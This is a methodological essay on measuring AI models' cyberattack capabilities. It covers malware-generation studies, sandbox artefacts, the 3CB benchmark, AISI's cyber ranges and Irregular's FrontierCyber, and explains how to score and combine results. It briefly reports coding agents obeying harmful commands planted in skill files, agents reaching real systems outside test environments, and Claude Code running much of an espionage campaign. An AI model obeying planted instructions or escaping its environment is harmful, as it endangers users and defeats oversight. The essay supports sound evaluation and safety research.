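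They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules that both programs trigger divided by the number that either triggers. Suppose an original triggers five rules, and the generated script triggers four of those and one other. The index is 4/6, or 0.67. The script would not count as an exact match, which requires the same set of rules.

Pianese and colleagues calculated these scores for the 212 test items whose originals triggered at least one rule. They also tested compressed versions of the models, which an attacker could run on cheaper hardware. All figures are percentages.

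| Model | Parses | Exact match | Exact match, compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 93.4 | 48.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 86.8 | 46.6 | 39.2 |
| Yi-Coder | 84.7 | 41.3 | 40.2 |
| Unnamed model | 78.8 | 30.8 | 32.0 |

For DeepSeek-Coder, 93.4 per cent of the generated code parsed, but only 48.4 per cent matched the original's behaviour exactly. Multiplying these figures as steps in the chain of probabilities would count parsing failures twice, because the 48.4 per cent already excludes code that doesn't parse.

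The 48 per cent figure may underestimate or overestimate how much of the code works. A script that reaches the same goal by another route can trigger different rules and count as a failure. Many scripts came close to a match, and DeepSeek-Coder's median Jaccard index was 84.5 per cent. A script can also trigger every expected rule without doing the damage, especially since only 7 of the rules concern Impact.

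The scores also cover only part of what an attacker needs. The models received step-by-step descriptions of the original scripts, so the test measured only whether they could carry out someone else's plan. Pianese and colleagues report that, in preliminary tests, untrained versions of such models weren't accurate enough to write functional PowerShell malware. That finding can't be extended to much larger models.

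### How a sandbox can give the wrong answer

Before the PowerShell studies, *From Text to MITRE Techniques* (Charan, Chunduri and colleagues, 2023) tested code from ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ten ATT&CK techniques most common in malware in 2022. Both models' code produced errors when the researchers first ran it in a sandbox. Some of it depended on another platform, and some had inconsistent packages or conflicting software versions. The researchers report that corrected code ran, but not how many attempts it took or what share of the programs succeeded. Liguori and colleagues criticise the study for relying on a few examples and having no reference code to check them against.

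Such errors aren't always the model's fault. If a script needs a package that the sandbox lacks, the model may have chosen the wrong package or the evaluator may have set up the sandbox incorrectly. This is another reason to specify the environment before testing.

Two of the ten techniques are particularly hard to test in a sandbox. A Scheduled Task may run at a certain hour or when someone logs in, so an evaluator who stops watching after five minutes could miss it. With Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion, the program is supposed to stop when it detects an artificial environment, so if nothing happens, it may have worked or it may be broken. To find out which, the evaluator needs to run it again on a machine that it doesn't detect as artificial.

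Other programs need a particular target. BBSwift, the malware used in the Bangladesh bank theft, would find no payment database on an ordinary test machine. A sandbox run would therefore show no effect, which reveals little about the program's danger to a bank.

Time limits can also hide an attack. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents would follow harmful commands planted in instruction files. Qwen Code was exploitable in 362 of 471 tests (76.9 per cent) with files from one model, judged mainly by the actions the agent said it would take. Yet the study verified almost no executions. The researchers attribute this to a two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox, which often stopped agents before the command had finished, and they warn against treating the low count as a sign that the agents were cautious.

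To avoid false failures, Pianese and colleagues supplied inputs the malware might need. They replayed recorded keystrokes for keyloggers and answered network requests with artificial files. They also installed attack tools that some scripts call and switched off the machine's defences.

But each of these aids can make a program look better than it is. If the sandbox answers every network request, a script with the wrong server address may still receive a file. A command that starts Mimikatz, an existing tool for stealing passwords, leaves most of the difficult steps to that tool, and the attacker still has to get it onto the victim's machine. These conditions are reasonable for studying what happens after a break-in, which was the researchers' aim, but they should be listed with the score.

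Evaluators can detect many of these errors by checking that a program known to work passes the test and that one that does nothing fails it. Crupi and colleagues did this for a benchmark of 460 ordinary programming problems. The reference solution failed the tests in 59 problems, and an empty or dummy function passed in another 27. They removed all 86, nearly a fifth of the benchmark. For malware, the original program can serve as the working example. In the 2026 PowerShell study, 24 of the 236 originals triggered no detection rule, so the method could not have recognised a perfect copy of any of these.

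### Why many evaluators stop at reading

An evaluator who reads code can use much the same instructions for every request, but one who runs it to check its effect usually needs a separate test for each behaviour. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for AI agents, used a specially written checking program for each of 13 behaviours, along with artificial data and local servers. It accepted a tool only if the checking program confirmed that the tool had the intended effect.

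Covering ATT&CK in this way would be a huge project. If each of its 706 techniques and sub-techniques needed only two environments, the evaluator would have to prepare 1,412 of them. Five attempts in each would mean 7,060 runs for every model tested. Many techniques could share a machine, which would reduce the work, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as success for each technique.

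Legal terms limit which models researchers can test. Pianese and colleagues left out commercial models partly because the providers' usage policies ban malicious use even for research. One open model's licence also forbade generating malicious code. The researchers tested that model on their own machine but withheld its name and the malware it wrote. Because of such restrictions, independent studies that run malware may cover small open models better than the most capable commercial ones.

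Safety precautions add to the work of running generated code. A program that spreads by itself could damage other systems if the evaluator isolates it incorrectly. Disconnecting the sandbox from the internet reduces this danger, but also cuts off the servers that many programs need. An artificial network can replace those servers, but it introduces the false successes described above.

Reaching the top two levels takes still more work. Pianese and colleagues deliberately didn't test whether their scripts would get past a company network's defences, and acknowledge that a sandbox lacks the noise and delays of such a network. *Unleashing offensive artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests adding generated code to breach and attack simulation platforms, which automate controlled security tests. This could make it easier to test code against defended systems, but the results would go out of date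 when the defences changed.

A practical compromise is to read all the programs and run a random sample of them. If 30 of 100 sampled programs work, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 per cent. That is imprecise, but a judge model's score of 59 per cent would still be clearly too high. The evaluator can also use the sample to estimate how often the judge accepts working code and how often it accepts broken code, the two rates needed to correct its score. Random selection matters because running only the most convincing programs would probably make the model look more capable than it is.

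## Tests in which the model's code acts on a system

In the PowerShell studies, the researchers ran each script themselves, so the models never saw the errors. An agent sees its own errors and can try again, which is closer to how an attacker works. Agents are also harder to score by category, because ATT&CK describes behaviour in general terms, whereas an agent needs a specific task with an outcome a program can check.

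### How 3CB turns a technique into a task

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) presents 15 original tasks for agents, each based on an ATT&CK technique. One of them, sshhijack, covers a form of Lateral Movement in which an attacker takes over a connection that somebody else has opened to another computer. (SSH is a protocol for signing in to computers remotely.) The researchers build such a challenge as follows:

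1. They choose a technique, in this case Remote Service Session Hijacking (T1563).
2. They set up a small network of containers with whatever the technique needs. For sshhijack, this could be the agent's own server, a remote server with a vulnerable SSH connection, and an important file.
3. They decide how the agent can obtain a flag, which is a secret string that proves success.
4. They write the agent's instructions and limit the number of turns it may take.
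5. The agent types commands into a simulated terminal. The software records whether it obtains the flag, then resets the network for the next run.

The agent succeeds by obtaining a flag, so nobody has to judge whether its code looks right. In some challenges the agent finds the flag itself, and in others the system releases it after the agent takes the right actions. In a challenge called deface, for example, a hidden service releases the flag once the agent has altered a website as instructed.

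The researchers wrote new challenges so that models could not have memorised the solutions. They published 11 and kept the 4 hardest private, partly to stop people from training attack agents on them. The private challenges also help detect memorisation, since a model that does well only on the public ones may have seen them before.

### How far one challenge represents a technique

3CB uses version 15.1 of ATT&CK, which had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. Its 15 challenges amount to about 2 per cent of that total, and each tests one procedure or a small group of them. The last column of the table gives one example of what a success would not show.

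| Challenge | Tactic | Task | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| sshhijack | Lateral Movement | Take over an open connection and read a file on the other machine | Signing in with a stolen password |
| bashhist | Credential Access | Find a password in a very long history of typed commands | Taking login secrets from memory |
| exfil | Exfiltration | Download a large file over a slow connection and compute its hash, a short value derived from its contents | Getting data past a monitoring system |
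| debugger | Defense Evasion | Write a program that behaves differently when an analyst's tool is watching it | Switching off an antivirus product |
| deface | Impact | Change a website as instructed | Encrypting the owner's files |

An administrator might do the exfil task as part of ordinary work. It shows that the model can move a large file under awkward conditions, but a reader who sees only the label "Exfiltration" could easily think the model had stolen data from a guarded network.

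The paper's own labels are not always consistent. It claims to cover all 14 tactics in its version of ATT&CK, but its list of challenges names only 13, leaving out Resource Development. The list puts a challenge about signing a program under Defense Evasion, but the results label it T1587 (Develop Capabilities), which is a Resource Development technique. Another challenge is listed under Privilege Escalation but appears in the results under a Credential Access technique.

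A more basic difficulty is that two of the researchers' aims conflict. They want success to show that the agent can apply a particular technique, but they also let agents reach the flag by any route. If an agent found an easier way to the file in sshhijack, it would earn the flag without hijacking a connection. The flag would prove that the agent reached the goal, but a reader would need the record of its commands to tell which technique it used. The researchers publish their runs, so others can check this, but they analysed results by run and left the study of individual messages for later.

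### When one success is enough

3CB counts a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeds in any attempt under any of the tested set-ups. Its rationale is that an attacker with plenty of computing power could find an even better set-up. This is sensible for a safety test, but two equally able models could receive different verdicts because one had more attempts. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of success in each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once 18 per cent of the time with 10 attempts and 99 per cent of the time with 228. Both numbers of attempts occur in the study, where the median was 20 for each model-challenge pair.

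Small details of the scaffold also affected the results. On the same attacks, GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML, a text format with labelled tags, than when it wrote them in JSON, another common format.

3CB treats a refusal as a failure to draw out the model's ability and scores it like any other failure, which is why OpenAI's o1 models did poorly. The researchers acknowledge that safety filters hid what these models could do, so leaving their scores blank would have been more accurate than giving them low ones.

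### OCCULT, where one label covers questions and actions

MITRE has also built a framework for testing models on attack tasks. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an alternative to all-or-nothing tests such as capture-the-flag exercises. A test designer places each test on three dimensions: the area of attack capability, the way someone uses the model, and the reasoning the task demands. ATT&CK labels lack the second dimension, so the label Credential Access can apply both to a model that advises a human attacker and to one that attacks by itself.

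One prototype test, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs, consists of multiple-choice questions about attacks. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90 per cent correctly, the first model to do so in these evaluations. Other tests had models act as attacking agents in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network, where Llama and Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier models.

Both kinds of result can carry the same tactic labels, although their scales differ. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest would score:

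score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 90 per cent then corresponds to k = 0.87, and a model that knows nothing still gets 25 per cent by guessing, whereas an agent that knows nothing will almost never complete an attack by chance. Averaging the two results for one tactic would therefore have no clear meaning.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, Dotter describes CyberLayer as a digital twin of real networks, designed to look real to the agent. Its results may still differ from those on a real network, because a simulation can only return the effects that its makers have modelled. An agent might try a method that would work on a real Windows machine and get no response, or succeed with a command that a real machine would reject.

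### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Isolated tasks leave out the uncertainty of a real attack and the way one step depends on another, according to *CyScenarioBench* from Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks. Percentages for separate tactics don't capture this dependence, so anyone who combines them has to account for it, whether they use Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework or a total such as the Cyber Weapon Index.

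The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, scores models on whole attacks. AISI says that experts built its cyber ranges by arranging weaknesses into a chain that starts when an attacker first has access to the network. The best known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

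In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

An agent needs a high success rate at each step to complete a long chain. If it had one try at each of the 32 steps and the same probability p of succeeding at each, its chance of finishing would be p³². A 30 per cent chance requires p = 0.963, and a 60 per cent chance requires p = 0.984. The later version could have doubled its rate of complete attacks by succeeding about two percentage points more often at each step. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry, but a gain that small would barely have shown up in a test of single steps.

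Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. Assigning the two versions' nine successes at random across their twenty attempts would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. On its own, the result for The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that the later version was better.

The second range, Cooling Tower, adds some support. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The early version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI explains that the early version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, which it had hardly tried to do. Giving it a zero for industrial attacks would have been misleading, because the category label doesn't describe the part of the range where it failed.

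Whether a model fails also depends on how much text it is allowed to process. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit.

These ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools at the time, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Their results therefore can't support claims about a model's ability to evade defences, even if it completes the whole attack.

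### Zero Energy, a range without a planned route

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first successes against it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

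Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The agent starts on a machine running Kali Linux, which comes with many security-testing tools. It can reach the company's network but has no login details for it. Its goal is to recover the stored hash of the main administrator's password on the research network. A hash suits this kind of test because the evaluator can compare the agent's answer with the real value.

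The agents received the goal but no advice on how to reach it. AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With only 12 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate extends down to about 74 per cent, which is still far above what any model achieved on The Last Ones in the spring.

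AISI lists many conditions that made the task easier or harder than a real attack and so affect how to read the result.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Reveals ability more clearly, but not how the public version would respond |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched | Easier |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off for technical reasons | Easier, at least for some routes |
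| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| A router error gave the agent access to internal services | Easier |
| The internet was off | Harder, since the agent could not look anything up or download tools |
| No human guided the agent | Harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear, since it had fewer weak points and also less ordinary activity to hide in |

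The router error matters most for the category labels. It let the agent make its connections appear to come from inside the company and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". A complete run therefore isn't good evidence about Initial Access, even though an attack from outside would normally include it. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

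Engadget also reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum capability. This is reasonable for the task the agents faced, because more money, a better scaffold or human help might improve the results. But the result isn't a minimum for the intended task, in which the attacker is properly outside, because nobody knows how many of the 23 successful runs would still have succeeded if the router had worked.

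The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised on the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Zero Energy's evidence level falls between those of a realistic range and a defended system, because it had automatic defences but no human defenders.

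Turning the internet off was both a condition of the test and a safety measure. In 2026 some agents reached real systems outside their test environments, so evaluators can't assume that these environments are sealed. That October, AISI reported changes to the security of its own evaluations.

### FrontierCyber and real software

Zero Energy was still a network that AISI had designed. In June 2026, Irregular went further with a benchmark that uses real phones, databases and other software. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company doesn't plant flaws or tell the agent where to look. It fixes three things for each challenge:

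- The environment is the system under attack, such as a particular phone with certain apps installed.
- The objective is what the agent must achieve, such as reading the owner's messages or remaining on the device after a restart.
- The configuration is the agent's starting position, including its tools, permissions, information and budget.

The agent may take any route, and a hidden flag confirms success. Some objectives closely resemble ATT&CK tactics such as Privilege Escalation and Persistence. FrontierCyber therefore has predefined categories for outcomes but not for the techniques an agent uses to reach them.

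Complete success is rare on such systems, so Irregular also gives credit for partial progress. It places markers that become visible if the agent gets somewhere it shouldn't. A phone's browser, for example, should not be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with an unusual name, and if that name appears in the agent's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the agent has probably got past a restriction. When the markers don't make clear how far the agent got, human experts review its progress, sometimes with help from a scoring model.

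Markers are more informative than a plain failure, but they work best for the intermediate stages that the evaluators expected. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) suggests also recording how often an agent repeats an attempt and whether it moves on before completing the previous stage. For example, an agent that reports finding a password, then spends an hour trying to use a wrong one, has made less progress than its account suggests.

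For its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular worked with OpenAI to test two models on 226 challenges, which Irregular had sorted into four bands by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

If the predicted difficulties were accurate, success would fall from each band to the next. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three bands, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular warns that the predicted difficulty of any single challenge can be wrong and prefers to interpret results across the whole suite, but here whole bands are out of order. I would rely on the comparison between the two models, because they faced the same challenges, but not on a claim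 that a model has reached a particular level of difficulty.

### What evaluators gain and lose without a known route

The main advantage of letting a model's code act on a system is that the model can succeed in ways the test's designers never thought of. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. One was in a widely used database and let the model run its own code on the server. An evaluator working from a list of known techniques wouldn't have written a test item for that flaw, and the model couldn't have memorised the solution from a public report.

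Some of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, however, use older versions of software with flaws that are already public. These test whether the agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack, not whether it can discover one. Irregular distinguishes the two kinds of challenge, but its headline figure of 86 combines them.

First, failures are harder to interpret without a planted flaw. The Last Ones has a known route, so a model that fails has missed something. When no flaw has been planted, an unsolved challenge may be too hard for the model or may have no solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy became much more informative once the newer models had shown that it was possible to get in. No one has yet shown this for FrontierCyber's Elite challenges.

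Results from different dates are also hard to compare. Irregular fixes the challenges and software versions in a "snapshot", but flaws can become public between tests. It therefore advises against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September, even on the same snapshot. 3CB's challenges stay the same from year to year, which makes repeated tests easier, but their solutions can leak into training data. *Autonomous Adversary* finds a persistent trade-off between rigour and realism in this field, and these two benchmarks are near opposite ends of it.

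Irregular also gave both models 22 smaller tasks in three areas. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, against 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85. In evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. A single average would have shown general progress and hidden that evasion scores barely differed. Twenty-two tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but a range without a security team tests evasion less than any other ability.

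Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI called hardened, in every completed run. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the organisations tested the model on different systems and neither "hardened" nor "fully hardened" is a standard measurement. Test conditions also matter. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Under normal settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

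### What running adds to a category label

Running an agent lets scorers observe what its code does instead of predicting it. It also supplies much of the information missing from an unrun file. A range provides the specific target that tactics such as Lateral Movement need, and the agent's instructions make the intent clear. If an agent told to break in lists the programs running on a machine, scorers can fairly label that action Discovery. Labels for the two tactics about defences remain doubtful unless the range has realistic defences.

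The record of a run is also close to the material that ATT&CK's curators use, since it shows a series of actions against a target. But somebody still has to label those actions, and an agent with a free choice of route produces uneven data. Suppose an evaluator labels 12 runs on an open range and gets these invented figures:

| Tactic | Runs in which the agent tried it | Runs in which it worked | Success when tried |
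|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Lateral Movement | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Impact | 0 | 0 | Blank |

The agent tried Persistence in 2 of the 12 runs and succeeded both times, so dividing by all 12 would give a score of only 17 per cent. Dividing by the runs in which the agent tried it is better, but still overstates the model's ability a little, because an agent tends to choose methods it expects to work. To test Persistence properly, the evaluator needs a task that requires it, such as keeping access after a restart. An open range can show which techniques a model chooses, and tasks like those in 3CB can then test those it didn't use.

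Success also doesn't show whether the agent wrote the code it used. An agent on Kali Linux can get far with tools that other people made, which is a dangerous capability but not the ability to write malware. An evaluator interested in generated code should save each program the agent writes and note which steps depended on it. AISI's observation that the models built and repaired tools in Zero Energy is valuable evidence of code writing, though it doesn't show what share of the attack relied on those tools.

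Zero Energy measured neither willingness, since the safeguards were off, nor uplift.

None of these tests scores the encryption program from the opening case. The agents in Zero Energy had to recover a password hash, and the Impact task in 3CB was to deface a website. An attacker with an administrator's password could probably install ransomware on many machines, but none of these agents had to write a program that encrypts the files on them. To test that, an evaluator could fill the range's computers with dummy documents, instruct the agent to make them unreadable to their owner, and check whether the attacker's key restores them.

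## Combining results by category into one score

An evaluator who has tested a model in many categories often has to give one overall result, for instance to a developer deciding whether to release the model. Three ways of combining the results are common. In the formulas, p₁ to pₙ are the model's success rates in n categories.

- Coverage is the share of categories in which the model reaches a chosen pass mark: coverage = categories with p at or above the pass mark / n.
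- A weighted average gives each category a weight according to its importance: average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.
- Success along a chain is the chance that the model completes every stage of an attack. If the stages are independent, it is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose an attack has seven stages, and an evaluator tests two models many times at each stage. Model A succeeds 6/7 of the time at every stage. Model B always succeeds at the first six stages and never at the seventh.

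| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, if one success is enough | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Coverage, if the pass mark is 90 per cent | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Average with equal weights | 86% | 86% |
| Success along the chain, if stages are independent | 34% | 0% |

The two models have the same average, 6/7, but A would complete about a third of its attacks ((6/7)⁷ ≈ 0.34) and B none. Which model has the higher coverage depends on the pass mark. With unequal weights, A's average is still 6/7, but B's is 1 minus the weight of the seventh stage, so B scores higher if that weight is below 1/7.

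The average is still useful if a person does whatever the model can't. Suppose each stage takes an attacker one day, and a model that succeeds at a stage saves that day. Either model saves six days out of seven on average, but B's user needs only the skill for the seventh stage, whereas A's user has to be ready to take over at any stage. If the model has to work alone, completing all seven stages matters more than the average, and B can't complete this attack.

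### When the stages depend on each other

The 34 per cent for model A is calculated as if success at one stage didn't change the chance of success at the next. This is rarely true of real attacks. A password the agent finds early may open several other machines, and a clumsy break-in may alert someone who then blocks every later step.

Seven hypothetical networks, each attacked in seven stages, show how much this can matter. If one network stops model A at every stage and the other six never stop it, A succeeds 6/7 of the time at each stage and completes 86 per cent of its attacks. If each network instead stops A at a different stage, A has the same success rate at each stage but completes no attacks. The same seven stage rates are therefore compatible with a completion rate anywhere from 0 to 86 per cent.

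Retries also change the result. With two independent tries at each stage, A's success rate per stage rises to 48/49, and its chance of finishing rises from 34 to 87 per cent. The gain is smaller if the model repeats the same mistake or if a failed try sets off an alarm. Retries don't help model B, but a different technique might. If one gets past the seventh stage half the time, B finishes half of its attacks, which is more than A finishes without retries.

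The simplest solution is to run the whole attack and count how often the model finishes, as AISI does on its ranges. This takes many runs when success is rare. A model that finishes 1 per cent of its attacks would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Evaluators who can't do that many runs have to estimate the success rate of the whole attack from results on its parts, and should say how they think the parts depend on each other.

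### Counting techniques in Anthropic's data

Calculating coverage requires no assumption about how stages fit together, but the result depends on what the evaluator counts. A model that succeeds with one technique for each of ATT&CK's 15 Enterprise tactics covers 100 per cent of the tactics but about 2 per cent of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Neither figure shows whether the model would be of much use to an attacker.

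Anthropic's study of real misuse provides some evidence on whether actors who use more techniques are more dangerous. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They summarized each account's activity and mapped the techniques in each summary to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics in that version.

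| Use of the model | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Malware development | 560 (67%) |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Impairing defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 54 (6%) |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, what other intelligence exists about them and how they try to avoid detection. Anthropic's model Claude grades the technical skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
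- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the requested harm and how the person used it. Programming interfaces and coding agents score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact, worth up to 30 points, combines the output of automatic safety classifiers with investigators' views of the actual or potential consequences.

The number of techniques correlated only weakly with this score (r = 0.27). A straight-line relationship between the two accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the score (r²).

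The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median account used 16 techniques. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so a simple count of techniques would have seriously underrated this campaign, which broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the attackers' scaffold, which let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out much of the operation by itself. Anthropic argues that ATT&CK has no category for such autonomous conduct.

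A count of techniques also would not have shown the rise in risk ratings over time. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

These results are a good reason to distrust coverage, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic designed the risk score, and none of its three parts awards points for using many techniques, so we should expect a weak correlation. Testing whether breadth goes with real damage would require comparing it with losses or successful break-ins. Guru and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when they removed technical skill from the score. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't establish that the most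 dangerous accounts are at the top.

The figures for individual techniques need similar care. The study includes only Claude users whose accounts had enough detail for the mapping. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through a network with ordinary hacking tools would add nothing to the count for lateral movement. The labels also come from summaries, so a step the summary left out has no label. Observing a technique also doesn't establish that the resulting code worked.

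The 54 accounts are therefore evidence of how people used the model, not of what it could do. An evaluator who weighted each category by its share of the observations could easily confuse the two. Lateral Movement made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, so under this weighting a model that went from never succeeding at it to always succeeding would gain 0.7 points out of 100. Yet the accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk.

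### Weighting stages by what they cost an attacker

Another proposal, from Google DeepMind, bases the weights on the time and money an attacker spends on each stage. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could drastically reduce the time and money needed for stages that used to require rare skills or months of work. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

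1. They analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven representative kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection, zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting (planting malicious scripts in web pages).
2. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most from an attacker. The stages are those of the kill chain.
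3. They chose test tasks for the skills these bottlenecks require.
4. The last step is to measure how far a model reduces the cost of each bottleneck and combine the results into a "cost differential score".

To check the bottlenecks, ten security specialists at Google estimated how many working days it would take to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and Stuxnet. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

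| Stage | Bottleneck in | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 attacks | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

With these shares as weights, the average becomes an estimate of the money saved:

share of cost saved = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₇s₇

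Here c is a stage's share of the total cost and s is the fraction of that cost the model removes. Suppose model B removes the whole cost of six of the seven stages and none of the seventh. It saves an attacker about 97 per cent of the total cost if the seventh is installation, but about 64 per cent if it is weaponization. Equal weights would give 86 per cent in both cases.

The shares are rough. Only one or two specialists estimated the costs of each attack, and a single case can shift the averages. Without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The researchers also chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, so an ordinary ransomware gang may divide its budget differently.

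Rodriguez and colleagues did not use their method to calculate a single cost score. Their benchmark weights techniques by how often attackers use them, not by what they cost. They report success rates on 50 unpublished security puzzles from the company Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30 per cent in malware development, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The results are old, but they still illustrate why weights matter, because the model did much better at malware development, which belongs to the most expensive stage, than at exploitation, which belongs to a much cheaper one.

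A model can score high for money saved and still be unable to carry out an attack by itself. A stage that costs little can stop the attack if the model can't complete it and nobody is available to do so.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk management for AI, took DeepMind's seven kinds of attack as the starting point for a different method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that the list doesn't describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is only one step. They worked out nine scenarios instead, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a sequence of events. For each one they estimate:

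expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success for individual ATT&CK tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, which excludes tactics that merely improve the odds. They also often leave out Defense Evasion because the estimates for the other tactics already account for the chance of detection. A scenario can therefore have far fewer steps than ATT&CK has tactics.

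They divide some tactics into techniques and combine these in one of three ways. Suppose there are two techniques, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working:

- If the attacker needs both, the chance of success is 25 per cent.
- If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 75 per cent.
- If either is enough but the attacker can try only one, it is 50 per cent.

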